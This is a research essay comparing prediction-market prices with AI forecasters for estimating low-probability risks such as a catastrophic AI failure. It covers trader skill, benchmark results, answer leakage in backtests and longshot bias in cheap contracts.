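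The economist Joshua Della Vedova analysed 222 million trades to measure how much of traders' profit comes from forecasting, in a paper summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* Retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The difference came from the prices they paid, since someone who buys at 85 cents has to be right 85% of the time to break even. Retail traders typically bought about three days before a contract resolved, when the price already reflected much of the news, while automated traders typically bought more than eight days before. Better timing accounted for roughly 70% of the automated traders' advantage, and most of the rest came from not paying the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices.

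Della Vedova concludes that profit depends on execution, meaning the price a trader gets, and hardly at all on forecasting. That goes too far if forecasting means knowing when a price is wrong. A trader who buys at 40 cents and is right half the time has bought contracts worth 50 cents on average, even though a coin flip would be right as often. Traders may buy early at a good price through foresight, or by posting offers that impatient people accept. The data do not separate these cleanly, and Della Vedova acknowledges that the split depends on which price one treats as fair.

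*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows with simple examples that a forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still profit, even without fees or spreads. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and its contract costs 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% is further from the truth than the price is, but buys the contract and makes 10 cents on average.

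Conversely, a forecaster can have a better expected Brier score than the market and still lose money on average, but only if there are at least three outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have true chances of 5%, 10% and 85%, their contracts are priced at 10, 89 and 1 cents, and a forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%. The forecaster has the better expected score. But if they buy only the first contract, which looks to them like the best bargain, they pay 10 cents for something worth 5 cents on average.

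Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster with a better expected Brier score can always profit in a sufficiently active market by trading every outcome in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. In the example, the forecaster buys 51 contracts on the first outcome, sells 50 on the second and sells 1 on the third. The expected profit is about $36 (−$2.55 + $39.50 − $0.84) if the trades do not move the prices.

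So the 3.14% probably includes people who forecast well, people who trade well and some who do both. All of them may help make the price more accurate. Market makers, for example, keep the gap between buying and selling prices small, which makes it cheaper for informed traders to trade. But only someone who knows something about the event can move the price closer to the right probability, and we can't tell how many such people there are from the number of profitable accounts.

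### Asking the skilled traders directly

If a few skilled traders make market prices accurate, the developer could perhaps ask them for their probabilities directly instead of using a market. It would average their answers, and nobody would have to attract thousands of losing bettors to a contract about an AI disaster.

The usual reply is that the developer would first have to find these people, which a market does not require. In the economist Albert Kyle's model of trading, informed traders keep buying while the price is too low, and other people's purchases and sales largely cancel out, so the price follows the informed traders even though nobody can identify them. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) reports strong evidence for this model in real prediction markets. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) adds a reason why better-informed people have more influence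 on the price. Traders with more wealth to invest gain more from good information, so they gather more of it, and they also make larger trades.

Skilled people would be hard to find on Polymarket. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several accounts and several people may share one. More than half of the accounts that Gómez-Cram and colleagues classed as skilled in their first test did not qualify in the second, though some may have had too few events left to pass.

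Even copying good accounts is difficult. Jia and Sun built a system that copied promising accounts' purchases shortly after they were made. It made about $44 on 283 simulated purchases, but would have lost about $12 without one lucky trade on the cryptocurrency ether. A live version lost about $3 on 20 purchases of roughly $1 each, and paid more than the original trader in 13 of them. The trial lasted less than two weeks, so it shows little about long-run profits.

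*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction markets with polls that ask people for probabilities and score them. Small crowds of people with excellent records were more accurate than larger, less select crowds, and the markets and polls were equally good at identifying such people. A developer can therefore find good forecasters without a market, but it needs a long run of resolved questions to do so.

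A more serious difficulty is that traders choose what to trade. Nechepurenko says the test measures whether an account picks the right side of the bets it has chosen to make. Sports account for 35% of Polymarket's volume, politics for 36% and cryptocurrency for 19%. An account might count as skilled because its owner reads basketball injury reports faster than anyone else or has inside information. Such a person would probably not trade a contract on AI safety, which helps keep the price accurate. If the developer asked them anyway, they could give a number without risking any money, and the developer could not tell from their trading record how good it was. The developer could ask only people with a record on similar questions, but nobody has a record on catastrophic failures of AI models.

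Skilled traders also need somebody to win money from, so losing traders are useful to a market. Gómez-Cram says the majority's losses fund the informed minority, and Crane and Strumpf cite a theorem by Milgrom and Stokey that perfectly rational traders who start from the same beliefs would not trade at all. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, a study of 13 million prices from the betting exchange Betfair, found that tennis prices became less accurate when a football tournament drew bettors away. If uninformed money only added noise, the prices should have become more accurate.

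This is a good reason for the developer to use an existing market on a popular subject, where bettors have already paid for the forecast, but a poor reason to set up a new one. People bet on tennis and elections for fun, but few are likely to bet for fun on how an unreleased model might fail. Without them the developer would have to subsidize the market itself, and would then be paying for the forecast just as if it hired ten good forecasters. The choice would depend on which gives a better probability for the money. In Atanasov and colleagues' comparison, selecting skilled forecasters mattered more than whether they traded or answered a poll.

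The developer can also ask an AI forecaster directly. It doesn't need losing bettors to pay it, and it can build a record on questions that other people choose, so its score need not depend on avoiding subjects it knows little about. That record has to be compared with market prices to see whether it is as good, and skilled traders make those prices hard to match only in markets where they have a reason to trade.

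## How accurate AI forecasters are beside market prices

The argument for relying on a single AI forecaster starts with the claims that its forecasts are at least as accurate as market prices on resolved questions and that they already reflect any information in the prices. The best-known results of 2026 compare AI systems with the best human forecasters, so they test neither claim. A system could match those forecasters and still be less accurate than the price in a busy market.

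### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, has 500 questions in each round. Half come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, the platform questions, come from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

In July the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, based on a significance test. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sides were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to show a difference, but that does not prove there is none. On the platform questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had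 done before.

The human forecasts in the comparison are old. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their platform questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, most of them later. The institute adjusts for how hard each question was, but it warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

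Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas teams consistently beat individuals in earlier trials. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a stake in the answer. But the institute also thought a new comparison was necessary and planned another superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from that round seem to be public as of early December.

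FutureEval, Metaculus's contest between bots and professional forecasters, has no such time gap, because both sides answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus says that in the spring contest it hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. It chose the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and scored their median forecast against the median of ten professionals. On a yes-or-no question the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1 means about 1% less.

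| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points a question. The interval in the table, which follows from that p-value, is wide enough that the professionals could be several points better or worse. But the improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be luck.

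In the summer, four of the ten professional forecasters still scored higher than every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The public Metaculus Cup points the same way, but the evidence is weaker because it has only about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a bot called laertes led the summer Cup on 20 August, eight days before the autumn Cup opened, with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but compares these contests to exhibition matches.

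Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a rough scale on which the best AI system scores 30, professional forecasters score 35, and prediction markets score anywhere from 25 to 50, with a question mark after the range.

### The score for repeating the price

For each platform question, ForecastBench gives entrants the price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due. An entrant could therefore submit that number without doing any research. Dominus calls the score that this would earn the "copier line."

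ForecastBench scores accuracy as 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores about 50. On 11 August, the copier line was 70.93. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but 204 of the 273 ranked entries (75%) did no better than the copier.

An entry can score better or worse than the market by luck. To see how much each score depended on the particular questions, Dominus took the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved platform questions and redrew each entry's questions at random 2,000 times. In this test, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market. Two, Cassi and the superforecasters, looked more accurate, with Brier scores 0.022 (p = 0.004) and 0.017 (p = 0.017) lower than the market's.

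Two entries appeared to beat the market, but that could be chance. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had any real advantage, about two (2.5%) would still appear to beat it.

The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with a limit that starts at 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, and rises by that amount with each rank. Cassi's p-value is about 40 times the first limit, and the superforecasters' is about 90 times the second. After the correction, no entry is significantly better than the market.

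Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve the uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench included as a benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because of its rank on the same leaderboard.

The test is also a little harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. The summary says that entries lost to the price they had seen, but the test compares each entry with the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. The later price had a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the older one, so an entry that copied the price it saw would narrowly lose. The two leaders probably beat the price they saw by more than the test shows. The harsher comparison should still matter more to a developer who can look up today's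 price.

The 442 entries are a limited guide for the developer because they span 33 rounds, and many are systems that nobody would choose now. Polymarket is also the only one of the four platforms whose prices come mainly from real-money trading, so the market in this test is weaker than the one that supporters of prediction markets have in mind. On this evidence, the best AI system may be slightly more accurate than a mixture of crowd forecasts and prices, but most systems are less accurate.

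### Why seeing the price helps so much

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Dominus found that the typical model scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price it scored 68.1, still below the score for copying the price.

Models that work from memory have no information about events after their training, while a market price reflects news that traders have read since. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on Polymarket questions, giving them only the question text. On questions that resolved after the models' training, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always forecasting the average frequency would have scored about 0.216.

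Searching the news made one AI forecaster more accurate than the market price. On ForecastBench's platform questions, Alur and colleagues measured a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.116 for their system without search or prices, 0.103 with only the price added, and 0.085 with only search added. With both, it scored 0.075, against 0.096 for the price by itself.

An AI forecaster that scores well on a test that shows it the market price may be relying heavily on that price. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) withholds the price from every model it tests, because models that can see it move toward the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. According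 to its written reasoning for one decision, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

A model can see a price and still use it badly, so this doesn't establish the second premise, that the model's forecast already reflects the price. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use prices on 856 Kalshi contracts about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call.

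| What GPT-5.1 received | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.264 |
| News and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
| News, transcript and price | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and adjust it | 0.147 |
| No model, price alone | 0.140 |

GPT-5.1's adjustments to the market price made its forecasts worse on average than if it had repeated the price. Better instructions removed most of the added error. Before deferring to a model that has read the price, a developer should therefore check whether the model beats the price on past questions.

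The model's adjustments helped mainly when the price was in the middle range. GPT-5.1 and the price fell on opposite sides of 50% on 70 contracts. The model was closer to the truth in 22 of the 38 cases where the price was between 50 and 70 cents, but in only 6 of the other 32. *TimeSeek* (2026) found the same pattern: models did best relative to the market when the price was near 50% and worst when traders were nearly sure. Dominus also found it among ForecastBench's entrants. The developer's contract would trade at a cent or less, a range where the evidence for adjusting the price is weakest.

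### Mixing the model with the price

Alur and colleagues ran the most useful test for a developer who can see both an AI forecast and the market price. They asked their system about 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded, as of five different dates. Over the resulting 1,610 questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price 0.111. Lower scores are better, so the market price was more accurate than the system on these busier markets.

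In hindsight, the most accurate weighted average of the two forecasts gave the market price a weight of 0.67 and the AI system 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47 for the system's weight. This average scored 0.106, about 4% better than the price alone, so each forecast contained information the other lacked. The sample is effectively smaller than the number of questions, because five questions about the same contract have the same outcome.

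On 76 ForecastBench platform questions, however, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and mixing in the market price did not help. The 0.075 matches the system's score when it had access to the price, so the price probably had little more information to add.

Kim and colleagues got a smaller gain. They put a weight of 0.7 on the price and 0.3 on the model that adjusted it. The mixture scored 0.1392 against the market's 0.1402, an improvement of less than 1% on contracts from only 70 earnings calls. Still, both studies gave the price about twice as much weight as the model.

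In *TimeSeek*, combining AI models narrowed the gap with the market but did not close it. Claude's Brier score was 6.8% worse than the market's, and the best pair of models was still 4.1% worse. The models' errors had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the market's, so combining a model's forecast with the market price could help more than combining models.

Alur and colleagues also tried their system on live contracts in August 2025. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). With so few contracts, chance could easily explain the gap. Without access to search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than answering 50% every time. Nobody seems to have repeated the mixing test on live questions in 2026.

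### How tests on past questions leak the answers

Most of these comparisons use questions that had already resolved when the researchers ran the test. The model has to forecast as if the date were earlier, but information from after that date can affect its forecast.

An AI forecaster can learn the outcomes of past events from its training data, even if it never saw the questions. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that any later text about an event's consequences can give away the outcome, which makes scores better than legitimate information would allow. Researchers can avoid this by testing only on events from after the model's training, as Alur and colleagues did.

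Search is harder to control. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but publishers often update old pages. When Alur and colleagues asked for information on a company's shares as of July 2024, the search tool returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an old page. In a subtler example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article contained no later information, but the search engine ranked it highly only because of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

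The choice of questions can also give away answers. Researchers who write questions from later news reports tend to ask about things that turned out to be newsworthy. A forecaster that knows this can guess that something happened because the question was asked.

Leaks can be large enough to reverse a result. On the 1,610 questions, OpenAI's open model OSS-120b had a Brier score of 0.108, apparently better than the market's 0.111. Alur and colleagues called this score a mirage after finding that 17% of the model's news searches had returned information from the future, affecting 57% of the questions.

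Their main system had a much smaller problem, with an estimated leak rate of about 1.65% of its search results. Even when they replaced every heavily suspect forecast with 50%, its score on ForecastBench changed by less than 0.001. However, the AI judge that looked for leaks caught only 16 of 25 in a sample that people checked by hand. To prevent leaks, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date filter, a model that screens the results, date limits on data tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers.

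Leaked answers make a model look more accurate than it is, so they cannot explain why Alur and colleagues' system lost to the market. They could explain part of why mixing the system's forecasts with the market price helped, because a leaked answer is information that a past price lacks. The improvement was only about 0.005, and the check for leaks did not cover the mixture. The evidence that the system adds information to a busy market is therefore weaker than the evidence that the market was more accurate.

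ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before the events happen. But nobody can score the forecasts until the outcomes are known, and by then developers have usually replaced the systems being tested.

### One forecaster, many forecasts

The single strong AI forecaster is usually an average. Alur and colleagues run their system ten times on each question. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs 0.1140. That gain is a matter of arithmetic. For any set of forecasts *p*ᵢ with mean *m*, and any outcome *o*,

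average of (*p*ᵢ − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + variance of the *p*ᵢ.

The mean of the runs always scores at least as well as the runs do on average, and the difference is the variance between runs. Here that variance is 0.0042, a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points between runs of the same system on the same question. The spread must be much smaller for events near 0%, but a developer who gets 0.1% from one run should run the system again before treating that number as its forecast.

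Other leading systems also combine forecasts. Cassi's system uses several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. Metaculus' *FutureEval* page reports that most of its winners average several forecasts and set a minimum and a maximum for the result. If the minimum is 1%, the forecaster cannot report a risk of 0.1%.

Adding more forecasts can make a combined forecast worse. In FutureEval's spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, the top ten bots scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08, because the median of a large group includes many weak forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues found the same with human crowds.

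The developer is therefore choosing between two kinds of crowd, a few strong forecasts selected for past accuracy and a market that anyone can join.

### What trading profits add

Some people who build AI forecasters say their trading profits prove that AI can beat market prices. Scott Alexander reports on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he met a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which is like doubling the money every two weeks. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% and prediction markets by similar margins, and Alexander believes them both.

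These are the founders' own accounts, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at a conference. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain a 57,000-fold gain if it came from many separate bets, as Alexander's description suggests.

An AI system's trading profit on Kalshi would show that some prices there were wrong and that the system could tell which ones. It would not show that the system is more accurate than the price on a typical contract, because the system, like Polymarket's skilled accounts, can choose what to trade. Alexander thinks that speed and breadth explain much of the profit. A person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, whereas an AI system can work through hundreds of markets a week. Trading skill matters too, as it does for people. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tests AI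 models by giving them real money to trade on live markets, where they must manage a portfolio and choose when to buy and sell.

The profits are consistent with the mixing results, in which the model's forecasts were less accurate than the price overall but contained information that the price did not. They are evidence against treating the price as the best available probability, but they give little support to replacing it with the model's forecast.

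The opportunity may also be temporary. The founder told Alexander that the system had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and that others with similar AI systems had begun competing for the rest. As they do, prices should come to reflect the models' forecasts, and a developer would gain less by combining those forecasts with the prices. This will happen first on the contracts with the most money in them.

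## Whether a low price or a low forecast can be taken at face value

A contract on a disaster at one AI company would probably trade for a few cents at most, so the developer needs low prices in particular to be accurate. The case for the market assumes they are, but bettors have a long record of paying more for unlikely outcomes than the chance of a payout justifies, a pattern called longshot bias. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, traces its discovery to R. M. Griffith, who documented it among American horse-race bettors in 1949. Later researchers repeatedly found it at racetracks and bookmakers. Prediction markets at first seemed free of it. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, note that a study of the Iowa Electronic Markets found none, and that on InTrade, an early commercial exchange, it appeared only in trades made well over ten days before a contract closed.

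### What buyers of cheap contracts lose

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, at closing and, where they could, on each of the ten days before. Counting both sides of every trade gave them 313,972 prices. People who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost more than 60% of their money on average, while those who paid over 50 cents made a small profit.

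The error behind that loss is small in percentage points. A 5-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time is overpriced by only 2 points, but its buyers lose 40% of their money. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a line to the Yes contracts, which gives the average profit in cents as −1.736 + 0.034 × price. On this line, a 5-cent contract loses about 1.6 cents, which implies a 3.4% chance of paying out. The developer would delay at either 5% or 3.4%. But for a 2-cent contract, the line implies a 0.33% chance, which is below the 0.5% threshold.

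On Kalshi, a maker posts an offer and a taker accepts it. Across contracts at all prices, takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%. Takers bought 57% of the contracts costing 10 cents or less. Both groups lost money on these contracts, and takers did worse.

Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias is fading, because the slope of the line fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in 2025. But the constant stayed at about −1.8, so low-priced contracts were still overpriced. A 5-cent Yes contract was worth about 3.3 cents in 2025, compared with 3.4 the year before. Heavier trading did not remove the bias either.

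### How it varies by subject, time and trade size

Le studied 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, using the equation

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price.

If *b* is 1 (and *a* is 0), prices are right on average. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so longshots cost too much and favourites too little. If *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme. These are some of Le's values of *b* for Kalshi.

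| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

In politics, *b* was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Le guesses that large bets by opposing partisans cancel out and keep the price near 50%. The difference almost vanished on Polymarket, so it may be specific to Kalshi. A contract on an AI disaster would usually have a distant deadline, and in most subjects the bias is strongest when the deadline is distant, but none of Le's six subjects is AI.

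Whether cheap contracts look overpriced or underpriced can depend on how their returns are averaged. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* finds that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% if every contract counts equally and 19.3% if every dollar does, though the second figure is uncertain enough that the true result could be a gain. If related contracts are first grouped, so that a whole election counts once, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Results also varied by category. Sports showed no longshot bias. Technology, the nearest category to AI, showed losses of about 20% by contract and 19% by dollar, with the second figure again uncertain. Weather lost 25% by contract and gained 25% by dollar. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that pooling cheap and expensive contracts, or distant and imminent ones, can hide errors in opposite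 directions.

The developer wants a probability, and a loss on cheap contracts doesn't always mean that their prices overstate it. With each contract weighted equally, Polymarket's cheap contracts paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, despite the 6.3% loss, because a tiny error in the price of a very cheap contract makes a large percentage loss. Weighted by the number of contracts bought, they paid out 0.23 points less often than their prices implied. An error of about a quarter of a point hardly matters at a price of 8 cents, but it is half of the developer's threshold.

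### Why people overpay

Some buyers may enjoy a small chance of a large win and knowingly pay extra for it, as people do with lottery tickets. If a fixed group of gamblers caused the bias, they should also lose more than others when they buy longshots. The Polymarket study identified the tenth of accounts with the strongest past habit of buying below 10 cents. Their habit persisted, as they made 26.6% of the next month's purchases below that price, but they lost 22.0% on them, only slightly more than the 20.3% everyone else lost. A mild taste for gambling across all traders would still fit these figures.

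Traders may also simply misjudge small chances. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which the average trader's belief is

*p* + *β*(0.5 − *p*),

where *p* is the true chance. The values of *β* that best fit Kalshi's returns lie between 0.06 and 0.12. With *β* at zero, the model predicts that makers profit most on cheap contracts, the reverse of what happened. With *β* at 0.09, the average trader puts a 10% event at 13.6%, a 1% event at 5.4% and a 0.1% event at 4.6%. Bürgi and colleagues fitted the model to price bands ten cents wide, so nobody should lean on the last two figures. But if beliefs behave anything like this, the crowd's opinion barely distinguishes the two risks that the developer most needs to tell apart.

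Fees explain only a small part of the losses on cheap contracts. Kalshi charged takers 7% × *P*(1 − *P*) per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars. That was 6.7% of the price of a 5-cent contract and 0.35% of the price of a 95-cent one. Fees therefore fell hardest on longshots, but they account for about a tenth of a 60% loss. Makers paid no fee in that period and still lost on cheap contracts, and the Polymarket study found losses in contracts without fees.

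The last explanation is a risk premium. Someone who sells a contract at 10 cents puts up the other 90 and loses all of it if the event happens, so they may want more than the fair price. Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, borrows a formula from the pricing of catastrophe bonds:

price = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *λ*).

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and *λ* is the size of the premium, which Yang estimates at about 0.18 from 290,730 contracts. For a 10% event, Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28. Adding 0.18 gives −1.10, and Φ(−1.10) is about 0.135, so the contract trades at 13.5 cents. Conversely, a price of 10 cents implies a 7.2% chance. Yang's summary gives 8.4%, which would require a *λ* of about 0.10.

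*λ* probably doesn't measure only a reward for risk. Yang estimates it at 0.29 for Metaculus and 0.57 for Good Judgment, though forecasters on both stake their reputations and no money. The formula also prices likely events above their probability, putting a 90% event at 92.8 cents, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found Kalshi's expensive contracts slightly too cheap. Yang finds almost no premium once more than $10,000 has changed hands, but on Polymarket the most heavily traded group of longshots lost the most, 28.7%. Misjudged probabilities seem to be the better explanation on Kalshi, though the Polymarket study could not single out any one cause.

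### Correcting a low price

One can correct a price without knowing why it is wrong. One method is to take past contracts on similar subjects, at a similar price and a similar time before closing, and count how many paid out. If 34 of 1,000 contracts at 5 cents paid out, the corrected probability for a 5-cent contract is 3.4%. Where there are too few contracts to count, a fitted curve can provide an estimate. Le's version raises the odds implied by the price to the power *b*, as Platt scaling does with a model's forecast. For a political contract at 70 cents a week before closing, *b* is 1.83 and the corrected probability is about 83%.

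At 5 cents, most of these methods give similar answers. At 1 cent they do not.

| Correction | Price of 5 cents | Price of 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Bürgi and colleagues' straight line | 3.4% | −0.7% |
| Yang's formula, *λ* = 0.18 | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Le's formula, average subject, over a month before (*b* = 1.32) | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Le's formula, politics, a week before (*b* = 1.83) | 0.45% | 0.02% |

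The developer would delay if it used Yang's figure for a price of 1 cent and release if it used either of Le's. Both of Le's figures are extrapolations, because the main analysis leaves out prices below 5 cents. The straight line from Bürgi and colleagues gives an impossible answer at 1 cent, but they meant it as a test for bias, not a correction.

More data would help, but the amount needed grows quickly as the probability falls. If each of *n* unrelated contracts has a chance *p* of paying out, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.5% therefore takes about 600 contracts with no payouts, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The Polymarket study has 3,647 resolved technology contracts with any purchase below 10 cents, but many of them belong to the same events, so they are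 not all unrelated. Kalshi's prices in Bürgi and colleagues' data run in whole cents from 1 to 99, so a 0.1% risk could not appear as a price.

Headline accuracy figures don't show whether a low price can be taken at face value. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *Whether Is Not When* that Polymarket's advertised accuracy of 90.4% a month before resolution counts a price as correct if it is on the right side of 50 cents. If no disaster happens, prices of 1 cent and 0.1 cents both count as correct.

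A correction also moves every contract at the same price by the same amount, so it cannot distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied contracts on Manifold, a play-money exchange, that people created about whether they would achieve their own goals. These contracts resolved Yes 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for contracts on outside events. Yet a correction learned from earlier contracts improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the prices were poor at distinguishing people who would succeed from people who would fail. Past payouts would likewise give the developer only an average risk for releases that trade at the same price.

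### What the price is a probability of

An accurate price can mislead someone who overlooks the contract's deadline. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, Polymarket's contract on a strike by 28 February stood at 20 cents. The contracts for 31 March and 31 December stood at 63 and 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely, but not that soon. Fan and colleagues treat such a set of contracts as a single forecast. Dividing 20 by 75 gives a 27% chance that a strike would come by 28 February if it came that year.

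Across 338 sets of this kind, Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned *when* an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would. If a reader treats a price of at least 50 cents on the nearest suitable contract as a warning of an event within a week, 24% of the warnings are right. Using the whole set of contracts raises this to 44.5% but lowers the share of events caught from 43.5% to 19%.

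Suppose a contract on a disaster within a year costs 2 cents and correctly implies a 2% risk. A developer that plans to replace the model after 90 days needs only the risk in that period. If every day is equally dangerous, that risk is 1 − 0.98^(90/365), or about 0.5%, which is the threshold. If most of the danger comes in the first weeks, the risk is higher, but the one-year contract would still cost 2 cents, so its price alone can't distinguish the two cases.

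The resolution rules matter just as much. On Polymarket, someone proposes the outcome, anyone may dispute it, and holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputes. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1%, and there is a 0.5% chance that voters wrongly count a lesser accident as the disaster. A fair price for a contract that pays $1 is then about 0.6 cents, and five-sixths of that price comes from the chance of a bad ruling. The same chance would hardly matter for a contract at 50 cents.

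### Low forecasts from AI

An AI forecaster pays no trading fees and requires no risk premium, but it can misjudge small chances as traders do. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) notes that researchers usually take the probability from the model's written answer. Any patterns in how a model writes numbers therefore affect the forecast.

The evidence on calibration from resolved questions is mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), all the selected models were better calibrated than the market on 1,367 Kalshi events, three-quarters of them sports. Li and colleagues found that the Claude models converged on the same hedged forecasts, but they also cite a 2025 test by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions. Hedging makes forecasts of rare events too high, and overconfidence tends to make them too low. These calibration results are also averages over the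 whole range of probabilities, so, like an overall Brier score, they are hardly affected by the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) got around the shortage of rare events by simulating them. They ran 15 cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity, paused each one twice, and continued from each pause 1,000 times with different random seeds. The share of runs in which an event happened, such as a particular disaster, is very nearly its true probability. They then gave 24 models a written report on each city and asked for forecasts. On 940 questions with true chances of 5% or less, the average true chance was 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less, but none did better than a forecast of 5% on every question.

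Part of this overshoot comes from the choice of questions, because Lee and colleagues selected ones where the true chance was low, and the models had no access to that fact. If a forecaster has only the general rate of such events to go on, it may be perfectly calibrated and still give forecasts that look too high on the questions where the event was unlikely. The models' forecasts did contain some information beyond general rates, since 16 of the 24 models beat a forecast based on the averages of other cities. A leading system with search might do better on real questions, because Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, and a written report leaves out much of what determines a city's future.

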